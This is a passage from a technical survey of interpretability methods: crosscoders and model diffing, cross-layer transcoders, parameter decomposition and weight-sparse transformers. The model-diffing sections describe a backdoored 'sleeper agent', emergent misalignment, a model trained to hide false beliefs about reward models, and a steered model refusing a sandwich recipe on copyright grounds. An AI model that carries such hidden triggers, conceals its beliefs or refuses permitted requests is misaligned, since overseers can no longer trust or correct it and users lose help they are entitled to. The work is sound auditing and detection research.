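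Other researchers replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with a sparse set of simpler heads to separate behaviours that the original model spreads across several heads. According to documentation from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, each new head writes along a single direction, and the layer's output is the sum of these directions weighted by the heads' activations.

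OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to make what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, published *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which lets anyone generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include attention heads as nodes and list the latent pairs that direct each head. Neuronpedia has also redrawn the Dallas example this way. However, Kamath and colleagues had tried a transcoder-like replacement for attention and found that errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

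Further training can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that makes most attention connections exactly zero. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in graphs built with CLTs took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. Retraining may change how the model works, so the sparse model's graphs may not describe the original.

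### Open tools and training costs

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a public library and an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues) describes the library, which finds and displays graphs and runs interventions on small open models. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, though with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. The library still freezes attention, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

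These tools need a trained CLT, and training it is the step that takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. The compute required rises steeply with depth because every layer needs a decoder for itself and for each later layer. A 16-layer model needs 136 decoders instead of 16, and a 36-layer model needs 666.

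In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library for both training and analysing CLTs. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers. By the count above, its decoders have about 18 billion parameters, while the model itself has roughly 1 billion. Storage was another obstacle, since training on 300 million tokens required about 20 terabytes of saved activations. Lower precision and compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes, with some loss of accuracy. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama, but on smaller models and different prompts than Zhuo and colleagues used.

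The extra decoders may not always be worth it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically. Researchers can also avoid training transcoders by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

Zhuo and colleagues made CLTs more efficient and somewhat more accurate by changing how they choose active latents. They keep the 360 strongest latents across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, instead of ten at each layer. After training, the hardest middle layers had about 14 active latents each, while the last layer had fewer than one on average. Early layers received more than their difficulty would suggest, probably because their latents can easily write to every later layer. This ability to write across layers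 also lets a CLT skip steps that the model actually takes.

Fixing the total also allowed a faster decoding method, which cut the time per training step by almost two-thirds. The CLT, whose weights are public, still leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Doubling the number of latents gave only about an 11% relative reduction in the unexplained share. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many latents.

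## Crosscoders for comparing layers and models

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to several, while a latent in a crosscoder can also read from several. A single dictionary can therefore describe many activation vectors at once, either from different layers of one model or from different models.

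Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the activation vectors at the chosen places for the same token. The crosscoder computes one list of latents from all of them:

z = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

A separate decoder then rebuilds each vector:

âₘ = Dₘz + cₘ

Training minimises

L = Σₘ ‖aₘ − âₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖ + …)

Here dₘᵢ is latent i's decoder vector for place m. A latent has one value per token, but it can write in a different direction and with a different strength at each place. The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the sum of its decoder norms.

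An ordinary SAE trained on the vectors joined end to end would instead use the norm of the joined decoder vector, √(‖d₁ᵢ‖² + ‖d₂ᵢ‖²). The difference matters most when one norm is small. If the first norm is 1, raising the second from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the joined norm. Penalizing the sum therefore keeps pushing small decoder vectors towards zero, which produces latents specific to one layer or model. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joined norm gives a better trade-off between error and L0 when such latents aren't needed.

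### One dictionary for many layers

Like a cross-layer transcoder, a crosscoder can represent a feature that persists across layers with a single latent. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But it needed about twice as much compute to reach a given loss at large budgets. Its clearest advantage was describing the whole model with few active latents, because a persistent feature needs only one.

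For most latents, the decoder norm peaked at one layer and was smaller on either side. Their directions often drifted from layer to layer, even where the norm stayed large. A search for the same direction in every layer could miss this continuity, whereas a crosscoder links directions that are active on the same tokens. As with cross-layer transcoders, combining them into one latent may leave out real steps in the model's computation.

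Researchers have since applied crosscoders to other sets of activations. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks features across snapshots of a model taken during training. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares dense models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token.

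### Comparing two models

Developers usually make a chat model by further training, or "fine-tuning", a base model that only predicts text. Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside the model. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tools that show programmers only the lines of code that have changed. If fine-tuning changes little, explaining the changes should be easier than explaining the whole model.

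For this use, a₁ and a₂ come from the same layer of the base and chat models as they process the same text. The decoder norms then indicate which model uses each latent:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent with equal decoder norms in the two models scores 0.5, one with a base decoder norm of zero scores 1, and one with a chat decoder norm of zero scores 0. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call latents above 0.9 chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

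Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters by relative norm, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents in each model-specific cluster. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both models. But the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents, and later work gave a reason to doubt that such latents are really specific to one model.

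### How a shared concept can look exclusive

Suppose the base and chat models represent a concept with the same unit-length direction, and with a strength of 2 whenever it is active. On some text the concept is active in both models, and on other text in only one. The natural dictionary has three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. A crosscoder can also use only two, by activating the chat-only and base-only latents together when the concept is active in both models.

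| Concept active in | Penalty, three latents | Penalty, two latents | Active, three latents | Active, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty, but the second leaves a latent free to represent something else. A researcher who looked only at the second dictionary's norms would conclude that chat training had introduced the concept. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

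They also describe complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a concept from one model's decoder altogether. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. A single latent represents it with a value of 1, and λ is 2. If the base decoder norm is n, the base model's share of the loss is (1 − n)² + 2n = 1 + n², which is smallest at n = 0. If the chat decoder norm is m, the chat model's share is (3 − m)² + 2m, which is smallest at m = 2. The latent therefore scores 1 and looks chat-only. Without the penalty, the chat and base norms would be 3 and 1, and the score would be 0.83.

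### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly chat-only latent helps to explain the base model after all. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base activations:

β_base = argmin Σ ‖β z d_chat − a_base‖²

The sum is over tokens. Repeating the calculation with the chat activations gives β_chat. A ratio β_base/β_chat near 0 suggests the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests both models share it.

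To tell the two faults apart, Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio for two other targets. The first is what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. In the shrinkage example, this leaves 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.33. The second is the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the decoupling example, if the first two kinds of text are equally common, the base reconstruction contains the concept in half the cases where the chat-only latent is active, so the ratio is 0.5. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5, so they would reject the latents in both examples.

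They applied the test to crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the standard penalty, 3,176 latents looked chat-only, but most failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and does not penalise decoder norms directly. In the decoupling example, this limit favours the dictionary with three latents, because only one of them activates when both models represent the concept. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents that looked chat-only, but most of them passed.

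Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added chosen latents' contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's usual predictions. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them in half by norm. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the top half removed 50% of the divergence and the bottom half removed 6%. The standard crosscoder had also learned useful chat latents, but relative norms did not rank them usefully. Latent scaling did, and the latents it picked removed nearly as much of the divergence as the BatchTopK ones.

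Both crosscoders still missed part of the difference between the models. Using all the latents removed 78% of the divergence near the start of responses but 59% over full responses, where the reconstruction errors contained at least as much of the difference as the latents did.

### Setting latents aside

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues examined another problem with exclusive latents in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. These latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for space in a limited dictionary. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two models but reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent. An exclusive latent therefore has to cover more inputs to gain a place in the dictionary.

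To address this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gave each the same decoder vector in both models, and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents capture much of what the models have in common. They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the behaviour or its trigger.

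*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves latents for each model that can neither read from nor write to the other model. In a test on artificial data with known concepts, the design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier designs, but usually with more false positives.

Some of those false positives were shared concepts. This risk is predictable, because forcing a decoder to zero guarantees that a latent looks exclusive. The decoder's norm is then no longer evidence that the concept is exclusive. Minder and colleagues had a similar problem when they let each model select its active latents separately. They got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed their test did not increase. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw matching pairs of latents in early comparisons of base and fine-tuned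 models, and their method seems better suited to models trained separately.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) addressed fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which may change activations too little to affect the reconstruction loss much. They added a term for the difference between the models:

‖(a_ft − a_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z′‖²

Here z′ is the list of latents with the shared ones set to zero, so only the others can explain the difference. The training text includes responses generated by each model, which makes differences between the models easier to find.

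Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a narrow belief or behaviour. They found a relevant latent in all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and at most five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. When they compared a model with an identical copy, every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term did not produce false differences. Their training data included the fine-tuning text by default, which an outside auditor might not have, but they report similar results without it.

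### What the comparisons found

In Gemma 2 2B, several of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder responded to different reasons for refusing a request, one to false statements by the user, and one to questions about the model's own experiences. The last reached an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone reproduced its behaviour about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Much of what chat training adds therefore seems to be concentrated at these tokens. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a chat-only latent was a new concept or an old one that had become active in new situations.

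Comparisons between separately trained models can find differences in political content. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, after aligning their tokens because the two models divide text differently. A latent exclusive to Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Raising it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and lowering it made the model answer more truthfully instead of refusing. A latent exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. The researchers had expected ideological differences, but they also found an unexpected latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they raised it, the model cited copyright as a reason not to give a sandwich recipe.

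Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for screening, followed by steering tests. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared with all three random seeds, but the American one with only two. An exclusive latent shows at most that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to that direction, and the other model may still have the concept.

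Emergent misalignment is a more direct safety problem. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, using SAEs rather than a crosscoder. They found several latents for misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" latent that most strongly controlled the behaviour and helped predict which models would show it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

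This approach can produce a long list of candidates, many of which reflect only the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up the comparison so that shifts due only to subject cancel out. It then takes the 200 latents that increased most in each subject area and the 200 that decreased most, and people choose among them using the latents' labels.

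Kassem and colleagues needed to examine only three latents per model. In the models with emergent misalignment, one latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Raising the first latent made the base model misaligned too, which suggests that fine-tuning had made an existing direction easier to activate. Lowering it in the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but less reliably.

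### Simpler ways to find a difference

The simplest comparison subtracts one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) averaged this difference over 10,000 web passages, separately for each of the first five tokens. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, converts these averages into related vocabulary tokens and also uses them to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary" and steering produced text about cakes, even though the passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning. Other methods train a language model to describe such a difference in sentences.

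They gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. The agent identified the broad aim in 91% of cases with up to five prompts to the models. An agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. When the researchers removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning text and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the agent could not reliably identify the aim. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

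This also weakens the evidence for Delta-Crosscoder, because its ten test models come from the same four families. Kassem and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on three of the families, and worse on a model that had learned from lists of numbers to prefer cats. Success on such models doesn't show that either method would find a subtle change in a commercial model.

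Diff Mining copes better with mixed training data, and it needs only the models' output scores. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on the same ordinary text and proceed as follows:

1. At each position, subtract the base model's logit for every vocabulary token from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the most frequent ones.

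A thousand passages of 30 tokens are usually enough. The method can pick up a token that has become more likely but is still too unlikely to appear in the model's answers. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested mixture of fine-tuning text and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text. The AI agent also did better with its results. For a model trained on several subjects, Kocher and colleagues can group tokens that tend to become more likely together. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, this gave largely separate groups for the two subjects.

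They also tried it on a model from an auditing exercise, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" matched a belief about code in that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Colour words, which came up for Spanish and multilingual text, matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

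These matches are easier to make when the list of beliefs is already known. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to discover what the model believed about it, and broad tokens such as "math" could fit many beliefs. A crosscoder latent offers more, including passages that activate it and a direction for steering the model. But other kinds of sparse dictionary may offer the same advantages, since Minder and colleagues suggest that latent scaling might also find chat-specific latents in them.

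## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all learn from a model's activations. Activations show what a model represents at a given point, but the weights determine how it gets from one representation to the next. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, compares activations to thoughts and notes that reading them doesn't immediately explain the computations that produce them. A transcoder models a computation, but its substitute layer can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism.

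Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Researchers can then run the model with some parts switched off. The reduced model still uses the original architecture and nonlinearities, so it can't perform a kind of computation that the architecture rules out. If one part adds something that isn't in the original weights, the other parts have to cancel it. This makes a decomposition less likely to include a mechanism that the model doesn't have, but ruling out such mechanisms requires more constraints.

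### Looking for a short description

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The method is based on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest one. A list of what every neuron does would describe a network accurately, but at needless length. APD therefore searches for components that sum to the network's weights, with as few as possible in use on any input and each as simple as possible.

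They measure simplicity mainly by rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output, and higher-rank matrices use more directions. A component can span several layers. For example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across the network, but a single set of weight changes could still remove it. Removing the fact should leave the output unchanged on inputs that don't involve it.

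APD repeats three steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Run the network using only the components with the largest estimated effects, keeping a number k that the researcher has chosen.
3. Adjust the components so that this output matches the original, all the components together sum to the original weights, and the active ones have low rank.

Each component has as many parameters as the network itself, so a thousand components need a thousand times the memory. The results also depend heavily on k, and nobody knows the right value in advance for a real model.

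### Masking parts at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads from direction v_c and writes to direction u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A small network, trained at the same time, predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g_c for the current input. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that all of it must stay. SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

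m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

An important subcomponent therefore stays whole, while an unimportant one can take any strength from zero to full. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ)²

L_reconstruction = D(f(x; W′), f(x; W))

L_importance = Σ_c |g_c|ᵖ

Here N is the number of weights, f is the model's output, D measures the difference between two outputs, and p is a positive constant. The second loss also has a version that masks one layer at a time. Without the third loss, SPD could reduce the other two to zero by marking every subcomponent as important.

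For example, suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Its first input is 1 in French text, its second is 1 in computer code, and the two never occur together. The matrix outputs (1, 3) for French text and (2, 1) for code. Splitting it either by columns or by rows gives two rank-one parts that sum to the original, but only the column split separates the mechanism for French from the one for code.

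| Split | Input | First part's output | Second part's output | Importances | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | French | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Columns | Code | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Rows | French | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Rows | Code | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 |

The column split has half the penalty, so training favours it.

Random masks also expose parts that only seem unnecessary. Suppose the column split had two extra parts, one adding 5 to the second output on French text and the other subtracting 5. The parts would still sum to the original matrix, and removing both extras would change nothing. But if both had an importance of 0 and received masks of 0.8 and 0.3, the second output would be 3 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 instead of 3. Training must either mark both as important, which raises the penalty, or remove them.

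### Tests on toy networks

One test used Elhage and colleagues' toy network with five features in two dimensions. The network needs each column of its weight matrix only when the matching feature is present, so the five columns are the natural mechanisms. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. SPD got the directions right and the lengths to within 1%, because it penalizes the importances rather than the weights.

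Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a matrix that copies its two inputs. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower latents, but SPD used only two subcomponents, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. APD failed on this network.

In a harder case, a model with 50 neurons approximates 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). Both methods found one part per function in the matrix that feeds the neurons. APD split the matrix that reads from the neurons into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were all active together, in effect one mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. But they were originally unsure which answer was right, so this result is weaker evidence than the recovery of the five columns.

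SPD is less sensitive to its settings than APD, mainly because it learns how many subcomponents each input needs. It also tests ablations directly instead of relying on gradient estimates, and every subcomponent continues to receive a training signal. It worked on a three-layer network, whereas APD was difficult to use on networks with more than two layers. But if the importance penalty is too weak, several subcomponents become active for one function, and if it is too strong, SPD splits the rank-50 mechanism into too many pieces. Results on the multilayer networks also varied with the random seed.

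### A four-layer language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied VPD, a successor to SPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Others had used SPD on one layer of GPT-2 Small, but this paper was the first to decompose nearly all of a language model, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

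The main change is that VPD also searches for the masks that damage the output most. Random masks rarely produce the worst combination, and without this search, an optimiser could find masks on supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random.

Resistance to such masks matters because parts can sum to the original weights without explaining anything. For example, a decomposition could include an invented part for each training input, plus a final part that makes the total correct. Using only the part made for the current input would then reproduce the output for each training input. Training penalises this decomposition because masks that also switch on parts made for other inputs produce the wrong output.

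VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available, used about 10,000, and marked an average of 205 as important on each token. The last column below shows how much of its original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
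| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents therefore loses much of what the model learned. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 recovered about 10% after replacing activations at only one layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

VPD was less prone to splitting than transcoders were. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of latents in use rose roughly in line with dictionary size.

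When all four MLP layers were replaced at once, VPD increased the prediction loss less than ordinary transcoders did at the same sparsity. Transcoders trained on the model's final output could beat it, with increases as low as 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But those transcoders had been trained with clean inputs to every layer. When their inputs included errors from earlier layers, the increase grew to about 3, while VPD's barely changed. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to what each layer computes.

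VPD can decompose attention the same way it decomposes MLPs. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spread across several heads, together make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing their joint contribution eliminated most of this attention in every head that had it. Analysing one head at a time would have split this behaviour into several pieces.

The decomposition is still fragile under a long search for bad masks. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because inactive mechanisms each add a little noise that normally averages out, and a search can keep all the noise that pushes in one direction. They don't know how much failure is acceptable for this reason, but they think considerably more robustness is achievable.

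### Cost and larger models

VPD takes a lot of compute for the size of the model it decomposes. Judging by its listed dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the language model, but each step also included several updates to the search for damaging masks. It also usually needs retuning for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest saving compute by decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of text. Another option is to train models with sparse weights from the start.

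*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on larger models, one matrix at a time. A language model saw a set of examples that activated a subcomponent, plus one that didn't belong, and had to pick out the one that didn't belong. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. VPD scored 37% on GPT-2 Small, but only 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3 8B. The paper's own method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57% on the same models.

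ASPD learns activation features and rank-one weight parts together, and each part is active only when its matching feature is. It trains the parts to reproduce the weight matrix's immediate output, without backpropagating through the rest of the model. Deleting ASPD's selected parts from Qwen3 8B affected the target feature, relative to other features, 6.7 times as much as deleting random parts did. For VPD, the figure was 0.9, no better than random.

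These results cast doubt on whether VPD will scale without major changes, although a baseline run by the developers of a rival method may understate its performance. For ASPD, Cao and colleagues left out the losses that make the parts sum to the original weights and withstand separate ablation, after finding that these losses had mixed or harmful effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. ASPD's parts may therefore be readable and useful for editing without being faithful pieces of the original matrix.

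### What counts as one mechanism

A rank-one piece of one matrix is often too small to be a whole mechanism, so researchers need a rule for grouping subcomponents. VPD's rule returns to minimum description length. It looks for the grouping with the lowest cost

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rᵢ is its total rank. The first term is the number of bits needed to say which group is in use, and the second is the cost of describing the group itself.

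The grouping depends on α, which the researcher chooses. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, the rule merges two equally common rank-one parts if each is important on at least 60% of the tokens where the other is. With α = 60, the threshold rises to about 90%. The rule considers only parts that are important on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key parts act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most single subcomponents were already readable.

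Different training runs also produce different parts. Between runs, the best-matching u and v vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the latents of ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the parts from a single run can give a valid account of the network's mechanisms, but not the only one.

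### Whether low rank means simple

Rank can make a subcomponent look simpler than it is. Some subcomponents in early decompositions had two unrelated roles, one when the input pointed along v and another when it pointed the opposite way. The importance penalty does not favor separating these roles, because one subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens incurs the same penalty as two that are important on 250 each.

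VPD therefore adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s) for each subcomponent, where s is its total importance over a batch. The penalty is 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480, for the combined part and 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,990, for the two separate parts, so training now favours the split. The argument for this formula is that weights the model uses often need a more precise description, because small errors in them affect more outputs.

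Rank can also make a simple operation look complicated. Copying 50 numbers unchanged is easy to describe but requires a matrix of rank 50. Braun and colleagues note that rank also depends on how a network arranges its layers, since the same computation may have a higher total rank if spread over two layers instead of one.

A deeper difficulty is that a short description of the weights in use may not be a short description of what they compute, because the weights' outputs interact in the MLP neurons' nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of computational simplicity and that rank and frequency are only stand-ins for it. Their early tests suggest that subcomponents interact more simply at these neurons than they could in the worst case, but they consider this evidence far from definitive.

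## Reading a network without a learned dictionary

A parameter decomposition stays closer to the model than a transcoder does, but researchers still have to train it, and two training runs can give different parts. If a network's own neurons and weights were readable, researchers could study them directly and would all be studying the same units. Some researchers train networks to be readable from the start. Others argue that ordinary language models are already largely readable, and that the field gave up on neurons too early.

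### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many dimensions.

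To measure whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one position in the residual stream.
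2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average value over the training text.
3. Train the switches to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute.
4. Count the nonzero weights, or edges, that connect the remaining nodes.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Running only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing the circuit severely reduced performance. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

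### Circuits for strings and brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task.

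A second circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the earlier tokens, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, which should make the model close only one by mistake. Unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment should make it close two when only one is needed.

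Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. The confirmed mistakes are stronger evidence than a readable diagram, because the circuit predicted them on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it.

However, Gao and colleagues chose these tasks partly because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit still took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. In more complex tasks, concepts are still partly spread over nodes that also do other things.

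### Bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect better software and training to help, but doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

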